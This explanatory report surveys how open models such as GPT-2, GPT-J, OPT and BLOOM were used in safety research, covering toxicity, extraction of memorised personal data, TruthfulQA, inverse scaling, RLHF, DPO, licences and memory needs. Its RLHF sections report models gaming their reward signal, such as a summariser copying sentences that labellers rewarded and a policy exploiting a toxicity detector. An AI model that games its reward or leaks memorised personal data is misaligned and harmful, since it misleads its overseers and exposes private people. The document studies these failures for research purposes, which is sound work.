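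| Further training on non-toxic text | weights | 23% |
| Further training on text labelled toxic or non-toxic | weights | 44% |
| Raising the scores of non-toxic words | token scores | 39% |
| Blocking a list of offensive words | token scores | 43% |
| PPLM (plug and play language model) | activations | 17% |

PPLM adjusts the model's activations as it generates text, using gradients from a toxicity classifier. It took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2, so Gehman and colleagues sampled only 10 continuations per prompt, which may make its result look better than it should. None of the methods they tested eliminated toxic output. An API that offers fine-tuning could support the further training on non-toxic text, but PPLM needs white-box access.

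### Personal data in GPT-2's outputs

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Apple and four American universities showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) that large language models can memorise individual documents. Many researchers had thought they did not, because the models make almost as few errors on new text as on their training text. Of 1,800 GPT-2 outputs that the team suspected of being memorised, more than 600 were word-for-word training text. One gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

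"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" defines a string as k-eidetic memorised if the model will produce it after some prompt and it appears in at most k training documents. Memorisation is more worrying when k is small. Any model will learn a city's postcode from thousands of pages, but GPT-2 reproduced some strings that appeared in a single document. Larger models reproduced more memorised text than smaller ones.

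API access would have been enough for the attack if the API returned probabilities. Carlini and colleagues chose GPT-2 partly on ethical grounds, because its training text came from the public web and they would expose only what was already public. OpenAI had published the weights but not the training set, so the researchers had to work with GPT-2's creators to confirm the matches.

The finding also held for an assistant model. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports extracting more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages from ChatGPT with $200 worth of queries.

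### Larger models and common misconceptions

If a model learns people's mistakes by imitating them, a model that imitates better should learn more of them. To test this, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. Lin and Evans were at the University of Oxford and Hilton was at OpenAI. The researchers judged the answers themselves and counted an answer as true if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" counted as true but not as informative. The table gives percentages of answers.

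| Model | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 43.6 | 54.3 | 10.3 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 37.9 | 74.5 | 16.2 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 40.0 | 78.9 | 21.9 |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.8 | 90.0 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3 175B | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |

A human volunteer gave true answers 94% of the time, and answers that were both true and informative 87% of the time.

GPT-J was 17 percentage points less truthful than the smallest GPT-Neo, although truthfulness did not fall steadily with model size. But as the last column shows, GPT-J gave more answers that were both true and informative, so much of the smallest model's truthfulness came from uninformative answers. Lin and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version, in which a model cannot avoid the question. GPT-J again did worse than the smallest GPT-Neo, but no model did significantly better than guessing.

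While writing the questions, Lin and colleagues discarded those that GPT-3 consistently got right, so GPT-3's poor score partly reflects how they chose them. The open models GPT-Neo and GPT-J provided a check, because they showed a similar trend even though Lin and colleagues had not filtered the questions against them. When a few words were changed to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, which makes it unlikely that the phrasing caused the trend.

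An API would have been enough for all of this. Lin and colleagues used OpenAI's API to run GPT-3 and to fine-tune a model that judged answers automatically. The open weights gave them a second family of models to compare, and anyone could rerun that part of the study without OpenAI's permission.

The claim that larger models are less truthful fairly describes several base models from 2021, but it does not hold for all models. Lin and colleagues thought that prompting or fine-tuning would help more than size, and a later appendix to their paper supports this. Among the largest versions of DeepMind's Gopher, OpenAI's InstructGPT and a model from Anthropic, truthfulness on the multiple-choice test rose with size again, though slowly. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it had been prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, and without that training the model still became less truthful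 with size. Gopher had no such training, but DeepMind had filtered its training text more heavily for quality.

Researchers still use the test. *TriEval* (2026), a lightweight set of safety tests, includes the multiple-choice version. But recent scores are harder to interpret because the questions have been public for years. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) warns that when test material is on the web, a high score may come from memorisation.

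### What OPT and BLOOM were used for

Zhang and colleagues at Meta ran the first safety tests on OPT-175B, so these tests do not count as academic research. They compared the model mainly with GPT-3. On 10,000 of the toxicity prompts, OPT-175B was more likely to produce toxic text than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. It also scored higher than GPT-3 (69.5 to 67.2, where higher is worse) on CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences to matched alternatives. The two models scored about the same on StereoSet, another stereotype test. OPT-175B gave more unsafe replies on sensitive topics than BlenderBot 1, a much smaller chatbot that Meta had fine-tuned on selected conversations.

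Zhang and colleagues suspected that the unmoderated Reddit discussions in OPT's training data were the cause. They also noted that OpenAI might have added safety controls to GPT-3's API, in which case the comparison was between OPT and a filtered service. Researchers can avoid this problem by running downloaded weights.

The bias test on BLOOM was more modest, covering only English and French, two of the 46 human languages in its training data. Le Scao and colleagues called the study preliminary and noted that little material existed for measuring bias in other languages. They used a version of CrowS-Pairs, which they had to adapt because the original was designed for models that fill in blanks. *GLM-130B* (2022), which describes a model from Tsinghua University, compares that model's CrowS-Pairs results with those for OPT and GPT-3. The OPT and GPT-3 figures come from the OPT paper, so the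 comparison didn't require either model's weights or an API.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), a Stanford project usually called HELM, ran 30 models through 42 kinds of test. Ten of the models were open, including OPT-175B, BLOOM, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. The team treated every model as a black box that takes in a prompt and returns text and probabilities, and assumed no access to activations. They spent $38,001 on commercial APIs and used about 19,500 GPU hours to run the open models. Open weights let them include models they might otherwise have had to leave out, but API access to the same models would have worked equally well.

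Liang and colleagues credited OPT, BLOOM and GLM-130B with greatly narrowing the accuracy gap between open and other models over the previous year. A consistent gap remained, and it was very large on TruthfulQA. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, one of the few instruction-tuned models in the comparison, scored 62.0%. A closed Anthropic model, also further trained, came second at 36.2%.

Their results also show how unreliable a single score for OPT can be. Zhang and colleagues had found OPT-175B considerably better than GPT-3 at recognising hate speech, and guessed that it had learned this from the abuse in its training data. In HELM, it was no better than chance at recognising toxic comments (50.1%). Both results may be right, because the two tests used different data and prompts. The prompt format could easily account for the disagreement. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test, OPT-175B scored 79.1%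 when it rated each answer separately and 30.2% when the prompt listed the answers together after five examples.

OPT was also used in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest held in 2022 for tasks that models do worse at as they grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports 99 entries and 11 prizes, all in the lowest of three prize classes. Entrants had to show results on GPT-3, which they could do through an API. The organisers then ran GPT-2, OPT and private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to check that a task did not merely exploit a quirk of GPT-3.

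One winning task asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models tend to write "fonder", the ending they have memorised. The tests included OPT but not BLOOM. OPT's accuracy fell from above chance at its smallest size to below chance at its largest, with a small recovery near the top of the range. OPT suited this work because measuring a scaling trend requires several comparable models, and Meta had trained nine sizes in much the same way.

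Extrapolating from these trends is risky. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the eleven winning tasks recovered in large enough models. Adding one worked example to the prompt removed or reversed the decline on every task.

In all of these projects, researchers gave OPT-175B and BLOOM prompts and scored the outputs. None of them trained either model to behave differently or examined its activations, so none of the projects is an alignment study in the narrow sense. This list is too short to prove that nobody did such work before 2023. But the pre-2023 studies that did change a model or examine its internals used GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, which suggests that releasing models with 175 billion parameters contributed less than one would expect from their size.

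### Open training data and saved checkpoints

Researchers who have a model's training data can look for the sources of its faults. Gehman and colleagues had the text of GPT-2's training corpus, and the detector rated 4.3% of it as toxic. They did not have the web addresses, so they traced sources by matching the text against OpenWebText, an open imitation of the same corpus, and found about 29% overlap. The matched pages included at least 40,000 that users had shared on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had restricted, and 4,000 from r/WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned. These counts are lower bounds because most of the corpus had no match.

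Later developers made this easier by publishing training data. EleutherAI published the Pile, the 800-gigabyte collection on which it trained GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, and BigScience released a large part of ROOTS, the corpus it assembled for BLOOM. A researcher who suspects that GPT-J has memorised a passage can search the Pile for it and count the documents that contain it, which gives k directly. Carlini and colleagues needed OpenAI's help to do this for GPT-2. Outsiders can also find faults in published data. When Meta used parts of the Pile for OPT, Zhang and colleagues found it "particularly full of duplicate documents". Duplicates matter for privacy, and Carlini and colleagues recommend removing them as a partial remedy for memorisation.

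Open training data also helps researchers check whether a model has already seen the test material. Liang and colleagues admitted that they had a limited understanding of how far such contamination affected the 30 models they evaluated. Anyone can search the Pile for test material that a model trained on it may have seen.

Researchers can find out when a fault appears in a model by testing its checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. Anthropic gave McKenzie and colleagues access to its private checkpoints, which let them follow inverse scaling through the training of one model, from 33.6 million tokens to 400 billion. Researchers can do the same kind of study with GPT-NeoX-20B's published checkpoints without needing permission.

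LLaMA was a step backwards in access to training data and intermediate checkpoints. Meta listed the data sources and their proportions, and said that all of them were publicly available, but it released neither the assembled corpus nor the checkpoints. Researchers who found LLaMA repeating a superstition or a phone number could not look up how often it had occurred in training or when the model had learned it. GPT-J was therefore better for studying where a fault comes from, even after February 2023, although LLaMA was much more capable.

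### Can a base model be misaligned?

Nearly all the faults described here are in base models, which nobody had trained to be honest or harmless. A sceptic can therefore argue that most of this work, not just the toxicity studies, only describes the web.

Lin and colleagues disagree. They describe imitative falsehoods as misalignment between the training objective of imitating text and users' desire for the truth. On this view, a base model is a good place to look for the problem because no later training has hidden it. They also found signs that scaling up could widen the gap, so their result was more than a description of the web. McKenzie and colleagues had a similar motive, hypothesising that predicting text actively trains models to behave badly at some tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) still treats such trends as important to alignment research, because they may reveal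 what a training method accidentally encourages.

This reply works well for TruthfulQA and less well for some of the others. Gehman and colleagues' attempts to detoxify GPT-2 do not need it, because they aimed to change the model. Memorisation fits the argument in theory: as Carlini and colleagues point out, the "optimal" solution to the training task is to memorise the training text, which no developer wants. But a leaked address is a privacy problem, and calling it an alignment problem adds little. The stereotype scores for OPT and BLOOM are the hardest to defend as alignment research in the narrow sense, because they only record which sentences a model rates as more likely, and nobody used them to change the model.

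Some failures appear only after a model has had further training. In one of the winning tasks in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a model must repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistake, but larger models tend to correct the mistake. McKenzie and colleagues found that this trend was stronger in Anthropic's RLHF models and in GPT-3 models fine-tuned on highly rated outputs, even though their developers had trained them to follow instructions. They could not have found this with GPT-2 or OPT as released, and relied on private models that Anthropic let them use and on models that OpenAI sold access to.

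## Training GPT-2 and GPT-J on human preferences

Researchers need weights they can change, human comparisons of model outputs and enough computing power to train their own RLHF model. OpenAI had done this with GPT-2 by September 2019. University researchers who trained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning in 2022 mostly used scores from automatic classifiers instead of human feedback.

### How the RLHF loop works

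Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a Stanford paper that proposes a shortcut, describe the usual procedure:

1. Developers fine-tune a base model on good examples of the task. The result is the reference model, π_ref.
2. The reference model writes two answers to a prompt x, and a person picks the better one. Call the preferred answer y_w and the other y_l.
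3. The developers train a reward model on many such choices. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for an answer y.
4. They train another copy, called the policy (π), to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model learns by minimising a pairwise loss:

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

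The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that a person prefers y_w. If the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other, that probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference, so adding 100 to both scores would not change it.

In the last step, the policy is trained to maximise

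E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and β sets how much that movement costs. For a single answer, the reward minus the penalty is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The penalty is there because the reward model has only seen answers like those of the reference model. Its scores for very different text are unreliable, and a policy that chases them may end up writing nonsense. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the reward model is supposed to favour positive film reviews:

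| Continuation | r | π_ref | π | log(π/π_ref) | R if β = 0.1 | R if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a warm and funny film" | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| "great great great great" | 3.0 | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 13.12 | 1.69 | 0.38 |

The reward model wrongly gives the repetitive text three times the score of the sensible one. With β at 0.1, the repetitive text still scores higher after the penalty. With β at 0.2, the sensible text scores higher, because the repetitive text is penalized for being 500,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference model. But if β is too high, the policy will hardly change.

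Most developers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this step. PPO makes answers more likely if they score better than expected, and limits how much the policy can change in each update. A value function, usually another neural network, estimates the expected score.

### OpenAI's experiments on GPT-2

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this method to the 774M-parameter version of GPT-2. All of them worked at OpenAI, so this is company research. They hired labellers through Scale AI to choose the best of four outputs, so their loss compared the winner with three alternatives at once.

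In two of the tasks, GPT-2 continued a passage from a book in either a positive, happy style or a vividly descriptive one. With about 5,000 comparisons per style, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for the happy style and 86% for the descriptive one. Using 20,000 comparisons gave no clear improvement. When the researchers removed the KL penalty in a related test, GPT-2 wrote strings such as "instantly easily easily easily".

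Training the summarisation model took 60,000 comparisons. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. But the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news, and labellers liked its summaries less than those from a program that simply copied the first three sentences.

Ziegler and colleagues had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. When they checked the Reddit summaries themselves, 26 of 30 from the trained model made only statements that the post supported, compared with 6 of 30 from the original GPT-2. They also suspected that some labellers looked for copied text because this was a quick way to check a summary. GPT-2 had learned to produce what the labellers rewarded, which was not quite what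 the researchers wanted. This is a small alignment failure of the kind that RLHF research is meant to study, in a model with under a billion parameters.

The labels were also noisy. When two of the researchers judged the same four outputs, they picked the same one about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Agreement involving the hired labellers was between 38% and 46%. A programming error once flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model stayed fluent while optimising for the lowest-rated text. Because labellers had been told to mark down sexually explicit continuations, the model soon produced only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only when training had finished.

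OpenAI released code for the method, with fine-tuned copies of the 124M GPT-2 and some of the human labels, but the public code worked only with that model. *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) describes TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), a library from about 2020, as a PyTorch reimplementation of this work, at first small-scale and for sentiment tasks. People outside OpenAI could therefore run the reinforcement-learning step on a small GPT-2 about three years before LLaMA.

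### Classifiers in place of people

Two 2022 projects used these methods. Both came from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, and they shared some authors, so they are not evidence of two independent groups.

In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) tried to remove toxicity, unwanted sentiment and repetition from GPT-2's output, faults they called "misaligned with user expectations". GPT-2 generated a batch of texts, and a classifier scored them. The researchers sorted the texts into five groups by score and put a group marker in front of each text. They then trained GPT-2 on the marked texts in the ordinary way, with a KL penalty but without PPO, and repeated the process. To get good text, they started the model with the top group's marker.

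The toxicity experiments used the 774M GPT-2 and prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table shows how often each method produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts after a non-toxic prompt. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger GPT-2 predicts the text, so a low figure suggests ordinary, fluent writing.

| Method | Toxic at least once | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
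| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| DExperts, which steers word choice with extra models | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 12.5 |

PPLM had done best in Gehman and colleagues' tests on a smaller GPT-2, but it made almost no difference here. Reinforcement learning worked far better than the older methods and reduced fluency less.

However, Perspective API both supplied the training reward and evaluated the results, so a model could have scored well by exploiting the detector's mistakes. Human raters saw a more modest improvement over the original GPT-2, rating Quark's text less toxic in 21% of cases and more toxic in 7%. They saw no overall difference between Quark and PPO on these prompts, rating each less toxic than the other in 12% of cases, although Quark did better on a separate set of story prompts.

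This counts as alignment research in the narrow sense, but the training signal came from a classifier, not from people. A classifier can detect whether a text is rude or cheerful, but not whether an answer did what the user asked.

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) came from the same two institutions and the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. To make such experiments easier, the researchers released RL4LMs, a library for training downloadable language models with PPO and similar algorithms, and seven tasks to test them on. They also proposed NLPO, an algorithm that stops the policy from choosing very unlikely tokens during training.

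They used GPT-2 for only one of the tasks, continuing film reviews as positively as possible. The smallest GPT-2 scored 0.49 for positive sentiment before training. PPO raised this to 0.60 and NLPO to 0.61, with little change in perplexity. Without the KL penalty, PPO reached 0.84, but perplexity rose from 33.8 to 41.9, the same trade-off as in the invented example above.

For the other tasks, Ramamurthy and colleagues used Google's T5 models. One experiment included every part of the RLHF loop. The model had to write a sensible sentence using a given list of words. Crowdworkers compared 417 pairs of sentences, and the researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 reward model on their choices. They then used the reward model to train a much smaller T5. In a new round of comparisons, people preferred the smaller model's sentences to those of a model trained on an automatic metric in 682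 of 1,269 cases (54%).

The improvement is small and the task is simple, but by October 2022 a group that included university authors had collected human preferences, fitted a reward model and used it to train a policy. Academics could therefore carry out RLHF before LLaMA, although this example provides little evidence about GPT-2 or GPT-J, and the work did not produce an assistant model.

Researchers also did theoretical work. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) lists three 2022 papers on fine-tuning language models, one of which argues that reinforcement learning with KL penalties is better understood as Bayesian inference.

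### Public preference data and CarperAI's work on GPT-J

Collecting tens of thousands of human comparisons is expensive, so most groups depended on companies to publish theirs. Three sets were available before LLaMA:

- **2019:** some of the labels that Ziegler and colleagues had collected for style and summarisation.
- **2020:** OpenAI's comparisons from a follow-up paper on summarising Reddit posts, with about 93,000 pairs of summaries for training.
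- **2022:** Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, which Rafailov and colleagues put at 170,000 dialogues. Each dialogue ends with two replies from a language model and a record of which one a person preferred.

Only the Anthropic set covers open-ended requests to an assistant. Researchers could have started training a summariser in 2020, but to build something like a general assistant they had to wait until 2022 or pay for their own labels. OpenAI did not release the data behind InstructGPT, its first widely known model trained to follow instructions, and Ramamurthy and colleagues complained that this made comparison with it impossible.

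According to EleutherAI's account of these years, Louis Castricato began building CarperAI in spring 2022 after noticing that nobody in the open-source world was directly trying to build models like InstructGPT. CarperAI aimed to enable every academic and industrial lab to use RLHF in its research. Within about eight months, it had 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers, and had released trlX, a library for RLHF on larger models.

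CarperAI is hard to classify as academic or non-academic. It was a spin-off from EleutherAI, and Castricato (2023) lists his former roles as team lead at CarperAI, head of language models at the company Stability AI and doctoral student at Brown University. The *trlX* paper has authors at Georgia Tech and Ohio State University, so it counts as academic research by the usual test. But volunteers and company employees did much of the work, and the paper came out only in December 2023.

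CarperAI's best-known demonstration repeated OpenAI's summarisation experiment on GPT-J. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial apparently from January 2023, describes the steps. CarperAI fine-tuned GPT-J on Reddit posts with summaries by their writers, trained a GPT-J reward model on OpenAI's comparisons, and then trained the summariser with PPO. The reward rose during training, but scores on ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one, fell slightly. OpenAI had seen the same pattern, which the tutorial attributes to the fact that people do not necessarily prefer the summary closest to the human-written one.

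The tutorial provides only weak evidence of success because it leaves readers to judge the summaries for themselves. Havrilla and colleagues later tested PPO on models of several sizes, using a GPT-J reward model. At roughly 6 and 20 billion parameters, human judges preferred the PPO model's summaries to those from the same model without PPO more than 70% of the time.

### Where the method broke down

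Havrilla and colleagues count three models that PPO must hold in memory at once (the policy, the reference model and a reward model of similar size), and a separate value network would be a fourth. They could cut the memory overhead for GPT-J by up to 75% by sharing layers between models and training only a small number of added weights, but these features came late in the period.

Training was also unstable. Ramamurthy and colleagues found that it often diverged if they left dropout on. On two of their tasks, T5 learned to repeat parts of its input unless they first fine-tuned it on good examples. Ziegler and colleagues reported that runs with the same penalty but different random seeds could end up at very different distances from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues tested a PPO-trained dialogue model from a well-known source, apparently CarperAI, and found no prompt or setting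 that made it do better than a base Pythia model less than half its size.

The most serious limitation for alignment research was the choice of task. Film-review sentiment is popular because a classifier can score it instantly, but it is a poor substitute for what people want. Ziegler and colleagues trained one GPT-2 to score well on a sentiment classifier and another on 5,000 human judgements of which text was happier, and labellers preferred the second model's output 77% of the time. The classifier missed much of what people meant by "happy", and a classifier for "helpful" would probably miss more.

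Both groups that wrote software for this research said a shortage of tools was holding it back. Ramamurthy and colleagues cited a lack of open-source benchmarks and implementations, and Havrilla and colleagues cited a lack of open-source training frameworks and datasets. Neither group complained that the downloadable base models were too weak. Both were presenting tools that addressed the shortage they described, so their accounts call for the same caution as the Alpaca team's. Still, they suggest a different obstacle from the one the Alpaca team named.

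### Direct Preference Optimization as a test case

In May 2023, three months after LLaMA, Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO would be a natural example of the academic research that LLaMA is supposed to have made possible, so its experiments are a good test of that claim.

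The derivation starts from the RLHF objective above. For any given reward, there is an exact formula for the policy that maximises it:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. There are far too many possible answers to compute it directly. But the formula can be rearranged to give the reward:

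r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put the remaining terms into the pairwise loss and replaced the unknown best policy with the policy they were training:

L_DPO = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

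At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.626 with β at 0.1. Training gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly. Training needs only these two models, and the policy does not have to generate new answers as it learns.

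Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks:

| Task | Model | Source of preferences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 large (774M) | sentiment classifier | higher reward than PPO at the same distance from the reference model |
| Reddit summaries | GPT-J (6B) | OpenAI's comparisons | beat human-written summaries 61% of the time, PPO 57% |
| Replies to a single request | Pythia-2.8B | Anthropic's dialogues | about as good as picking the best of 128 samples with a reward model |

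The models used to test direct preference optimisation (DPO) included Pythia, a family that EleutherAI released in December 2022 for studying how language models develop during training, and a GPT-J model that CarperAI had fine-tuned to summarise text. Both sets of human comparisons were already public. DPO requires open weights because it adjusts them using the probabilities of both answers in each comparison, but none of the models was LLaMA, and the weights available before it were good enough to show that DPO worked.

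The evidence for DPO's quality is reasonable but imperfect. GPT-4 judged the summaries and replies, and its ratings changed with the wording of its instructions. In a separate study, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above the human-written ones only 36% of the time, and PPO's 26%.

These experiments provide less evidence about assistant models. Two of the three tasks were sentiment and summarisation, and in the third GPT-4 rated how helpful a single reply was. These results don't show that a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model resembled a commercial assistant closely enough to be worth studying as one. Other groups chose LLaMA-class models for preference training in 2023, including for AlpacaFarm and Safe RLHF.

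The timing is harder to interpret. Ziegler and colleagues had already written the formula for the best policy in 2019, and used it to show that PPO fell well short of the optimum unless they trained for longer. The pairwise preference model dates from 1952. A university group could have run the film-review and summarisation experiments in 2021 with GPT-J and OpenAI's comparisons, using people as judges instead of GPT-4. It could have run the dialogue experiment in 2022 with GPT-J and Anthropic's data.

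LLaMA may have encouraged the work by making people expect that better open models would soon need this kind of training. But ChatGPT is at least as good an explanation, since the GPT-J tutorial, which appeared before LLaMA, already describes RLHF as a hot topic in academia and industry because of ChatGPT. The experiments show only that a lack of suitable models had not prevented the work from happening sooner, not whether LLaMA or ChatGPT mattered more.

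DPO has since become a standard method. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reviews it, and the book *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) has a section presenting it as an alternative to training a reward model. These works are good evidence of its place in research, but they don't show how many of the models that companies release in 2026 depend on it.

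## Licences, application forms and memory

A university group that wanted to study a downloadable model also needed permission to use it and a machine with enough memory to hold it. Permission became harder to get with LLaMA, so licensing can't explain why academics would have started in February 2023. Memory was a serious obstacle to using OPT-175B or BLOOM, but much less of one for GPT-J, which is slightly smaller than the smallest LLaMA.

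### What the licences allowed

| Model | Licence | Who could get the weights | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | modified MIT | anyone | yes |
| GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B | Apache 2.0 | anyone | yes |
| OPT, up to 66B | Meta's own | anyone | no |
| OPT-175B | Meta's own | researchers, on request | no |
| BLOOM | Responsible AI License | anyone | yes, apart from a list of forbidden uses |
| LLaMA | Meta's own | researchers, on request | no |

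The MIT and Apache licences let anyone use, change, share and sell the software, as long as they keep the copyright and licence notices. OpenAI also asked people to use GPT-2 responsibly and label text it generated. BLOOM's licence forbids certain uses, such as giving medical advice or spreading false information to harm someone, and anyone who shares a modified BLOOM must pass these restrictions on. None of the licences in the table stops a university from experimenting on a model and publishing the results.

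Zhang and colleagues explain that Meta limited OPT to non-commercial use so that researchers could measure the limitations of large models before companies deployed them widely. They also hoped to encourage research that companies might have little interest in doing. EleutherAI's Connor Leahy told IEEE Spectrum that the release of OPT-175B "falls short of truly open" because of its conditions, but he called it a good step for open science.

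LLaMA's terms were nearly identical to OPT-175B's. Meta offered both models to academic researchers, people in government and civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories. For LLaMA, it added that it would grant access case by case. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes Meta as saying the licence was non-commercial to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

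Access rules for smaller models became stricter with LLaMA. In 2022 a student could download GPT-J or OPT-6.7B without asking anyone, but in February 2023 a student had to apply for LLaMA-7B. If licences and application forms had kept academics out of alignment research, LLaMA should have made the problem worse.

A licence did restrict the Alpaca project. Taori and colleagues had to forbid commercial use of Alpaca because LLaMA's licence forbade it. They also had to because Alpaca's training data came from text-davinci-003, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using that model to develop competing ones. The group published the data and the training recipe straight away, but asked Meta for guidance before releasing the weights. Neither restriction would have applied if they had fine-tuned GPT-J on instructions written by people.

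### The leak and Llama 2

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and began taking requests for access. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that someone posted a torrent of the model, a link for peer-to-peer downloading, on the forum 4chan on 3 March. Meta did not deny the leak when Vice asked, and said that some people had tried to circumvent the approval process. It also sent GitHub a takedown notice claiming that a copy of the model hosted there infringed its copyright. But Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would not give up its open research practices.

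The leak does not support the licensing explanation. People no longer needed Meta's approval to get the weights, but the licence still applied, so a university researcher who wanted to publish a modified LLaMA had the same reason to consult Meta as before. Taori and colleagues consulted Meta even though the original weights were already circulating. The leak probably mattered more to hobbyists, whom Meta had not invited to apply, than to academics, whom Meta had listed first among those who could.

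Even for someone who ignored the licence, the leak only made LLaMA about as easy to get as GPT-J had been since June 2021. GPT-J was nearly the same size and had been legal to use for almost two years, so if academics rushed to LLaMA after the leak, they must have wanted it for some reason other than ease of access.

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed commercial use, except by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which needed separate permission. Academics could now work with companies on the model and share their modified copies more easily. This may have contributed to growth later in 2023, but Alpaca had come out four months earlier, so the new terms can't explain the earliest work on LLaMA. The terms were still stricter than GPT-J's, for example in prohibiting the use of Llama 2's output to improve other large language models.

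### How much memory a model needs

At the usual 16-bit precision, each parameter takes 2 bytes, so the weights of a model with N billion parameters take up 2N gigabytes. Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, requires much more. Most developers use an algorithm called Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight. They typically store these, and a more precise copy of the weight itself, at 4 bytes each:

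2 (weight) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (precise copy) + 4 + 4 (running averages) = 16 bytes per parameter

The table applies this to the main models. It leaves out activations, so all the figures are lower bounds.

| Model | Parameters | Weights only | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 3 GB | 24 GB |
| GPT-J | 6B | 12 GB | 96 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7B | 13 GB | 107 GB |
| LLaMA-13B | 13B | 26 GB | 208 GB |
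| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20B | 40 GB | 320 GB |
| LLaMA-65B | 65B | 130 GB | 1,040 GB |
| OPT-175B | 175B | 350 GB | 2,800 GB |
| BLOOM | 176B | 352 GB | 2,816 GB |

From late 2020, the best consumer graphics cards had 24 GB of memory and the best data-centre cards had 80 GB. The weights of GPT-J and LLaMA-7B fit on one 24 GB card. Holding OPT-175B's weights takes at least five 80 GB cards, and fully fine-tuning the model takes at least 35.

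Running a model takes further memory, because a transformer stores two vectors per layer for each token it has processed, to avoid recomputing them. OPT-175B has 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers, so at two bytes per number each token adds 2 × 96 × 12,288 × 2 bytes, or 4.7 megabytes. A text of 2,048 tokens adds almost 10 GB. For GPT-J and LLaMA-7B, the same text adds only about 1 GB. In practice the total can be higher. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reproduces a tweet, posted the day after the leak, from someone who had loaded LLaMA-7B in about 22 GB. This is only one person's report, but it suggests that even the smallest LLaMA could be a tight fit on a consumer card.

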